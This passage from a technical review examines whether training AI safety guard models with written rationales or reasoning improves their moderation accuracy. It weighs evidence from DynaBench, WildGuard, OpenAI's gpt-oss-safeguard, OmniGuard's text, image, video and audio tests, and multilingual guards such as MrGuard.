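| Labels and rationales, then reinforcement learning | 68.0 | 75.4 |

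Rationales did not help on DynaBench, where the decisions have the most steps. This may be because of how the researchers made the training labels. GPT-4o judged each conversation against one rule at a time, and the researchers combined its answers into a single label. Even the label-only guard therefore learned from the results of a step-by-step procedure.

On WildGuard, the version with rationales scored 14.8 points higher than the label-only version. But it had also gone through reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples, in which a model tries several outputs and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The label-only version had no such stage, so the gain could come from the rationales or the reinforcement learning.

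Other teams disagree about how much reinforcement learning contributes. Before reinforcement learning, the guard in *YuFeng-XGuard* generally did at least as well when it gave its verdict first as when it explained first. Its developers conclude that reinforcement learning then aligned its reasoning with correct verdicts. When the NVIDIA researchers tried reinforcement learning on difficult examples, average F1 fell by 1.1 points.

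On DynaBench, reasoning raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard only slightly, from 72.5 to 73.1, and lowered GuardReasoner-8B's from 51.1 to 22.0. Yet reasoning raised GuardReasoner's average on ordinary safety tests from 75.1 to 81.5. GuardReasoner was trained on rationales about harmful prompts and replies, so it may reason that an unauthorized discount harms no one and overlook the rule against discounts. Training on rationales can therefore tie a guard more closely to its original policy and make it worse at following a new one.

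Li and colleagues, who built the latent guard LPG, tested whether guards follow the policy they are given. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy, and checked whether the guard changed its verdict to safe. An ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 did so 64% of the time, and a version that reasons first did so 82% of the time. Neither was a specialized guard, so the difference between them can't come from learning a guard's rationales. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict only 36% of the time, even though it was trained partly on written policies.

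The reasoning version of Qwen3 was also less sensitive to the order of the rules. Its verdicts agreed across orders 89% of the time, compared with 80% for the ordinary version. A guard that matches a rule to a message shouldn't be affected by the order of the rules or the presence of unrelated ones, so both results support the prediction about steps.

Li and colleagues doubt that moderation resembles mathematics. A calculation has a definite sequence of intermediate results, while a safety verdict depends on which rule applies and what the user intends, both of which people can describe in many ways. Yet in their tests, written reasoning did better than no reasoning, though the baseline may have been weak.

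Hoover and colleagues have already recorded how many logical steps each DynaBench conversation requires. Comparing their label-only and reasoning guards at each number of steps would test the prediction much more directly. If reasoning helped equally with one step and with five, some other effect of the training would better explain the improvement.

### OpenAI's policy-reading models

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that read a policy and reason about it before labelling a text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives several policies at once and gets credit for a text only if its labels are correct under all of them.

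| Model | Share of texts fully correct |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| OpenAI's internal safety reasoner | 52.2% |

OpenAI made the safeguard models by training the ordinary gpt-oss models further. The ordinary models also reason, so the gains of 11.5 and 13.8 points show the value of that further training rather than of reasoning itself. The comparison includes no label-only classifier.

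The report does say that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* suggests using the models when a subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, when developers have too few examples to train a classifier for each risk, or when speed matters less than an explanation. Under this advice, reasoning is mainly a substitute for labels that a developer doesn't yet have. OpenAI first runs smaller classifiers to select content for its internal reasoning model to assess.

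### Text, images, video and audio

A message can be worrying even when its content in each medium is harmless on its own. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the words "I want to fly" with a picture of someone standing on a rooftop. A guard has to connect the two to recognize the risk of suicide.

OmniGuard is based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and was trained on more than 210,000 examples. It gives a verdict, then any categories of harm, then an explanation. The training explanations came from three other models, one for text, one for images and video, and one for audio. All three were given the correct labels. The audio model was about the same size as OmniGuard, and the other two were much larger. The researchers also trained the same base model without the explanations. The table gives average F1 for each medium alone.

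| Medium | Labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Images | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Video | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| Audio | 63.7 | 65.8 |

These gains of 1.2 to 2.1 points come from training, because OmniGuard gives its verdict before it explains. But each version was trained only once, so part of the gains may be due to chance.

The contrast was sharper on three tests that combine text with images, video or audio. Label-only training lowered accuracy below the original Qwen model's on the video and audio tests, while training with explanations raised accuracy on all three. The training set contained 2,240 combinations of text and images but none of text with video or audio.

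Accuracy is a poor measure on these tests, however. The researchers say they report accuracy alone when every example in a test is unsafe, and they report only accuracy for all three tests. If all three contain only unsafe examples, a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. Explanations may have taught OmniGuard to connect the two media, or they may have made it more likely to flag unfamiliar inputs. Testing it on harmless combinations, such as "I want to fly" with a picture of an airport, would help show which happened.

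The teachers might also have supplied knowledge that the base model lacked. The experiment doesn't include explanations from a weaker teacher or borrowed from other examples. When Alderete and colleagues tried borrowed explanations on a text guard, about half of the benefit remained.

The researchers also tested transfer by leaving one medium out of training. F1 on the missing medium was 1.5 to 3.4 points lower for text, images and video, and half a point higher for audio. They did not repeat the test with label-only training, so the good transfer may not be due to the explanations. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which presents a later guard for the same four media, does not resolve this either, because its ablation compares only versions that reason.

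### Languages

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) trained MrGuard, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, to explain its verdicts in English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. It did much better than other guards in these languages and in several it had not been trained on. However, the other guards were trained on different, mostly English data, and MrGuard also went through reinforcement learning.

None of the paper's ablations removes the rationales, so they can't show what the rationales contributed. One ablation removed the reward for reasoning in the language of the message. MrGuard then reasoned mostly in English, and its F1 on three test sets changed by less than half a point. Explanations in the user's own language may still help the people who read them, but they did not make the verdicts noticeably better.

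In *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the small-data comparison missing from the NVIDIA study. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 English examples, once with labels alone and once to reason. The reasoning versions did better in all six languages tested (English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Bengali and Hindi), which supports the claim that reasoning helps when examples are scarce.

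The comparison with the label-only version doesn't isolate the effect of the rationales. The full method first trained the guard on reasoning from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that had seen the correct labels. It then added reinforcement learning, so the guard also received more training than the label-only version.

The benefit also varied by language. After reasoning training, the guard's F1 on ToxicChat was 84.9 in English but 72.9 in Bengali, and the researchers observed that reasoning can widen this gap. They then trained the guard to prefer correct reasoning from one language over its own failed reasoning in another, but this raised the Bengali score by only 0.6 points.
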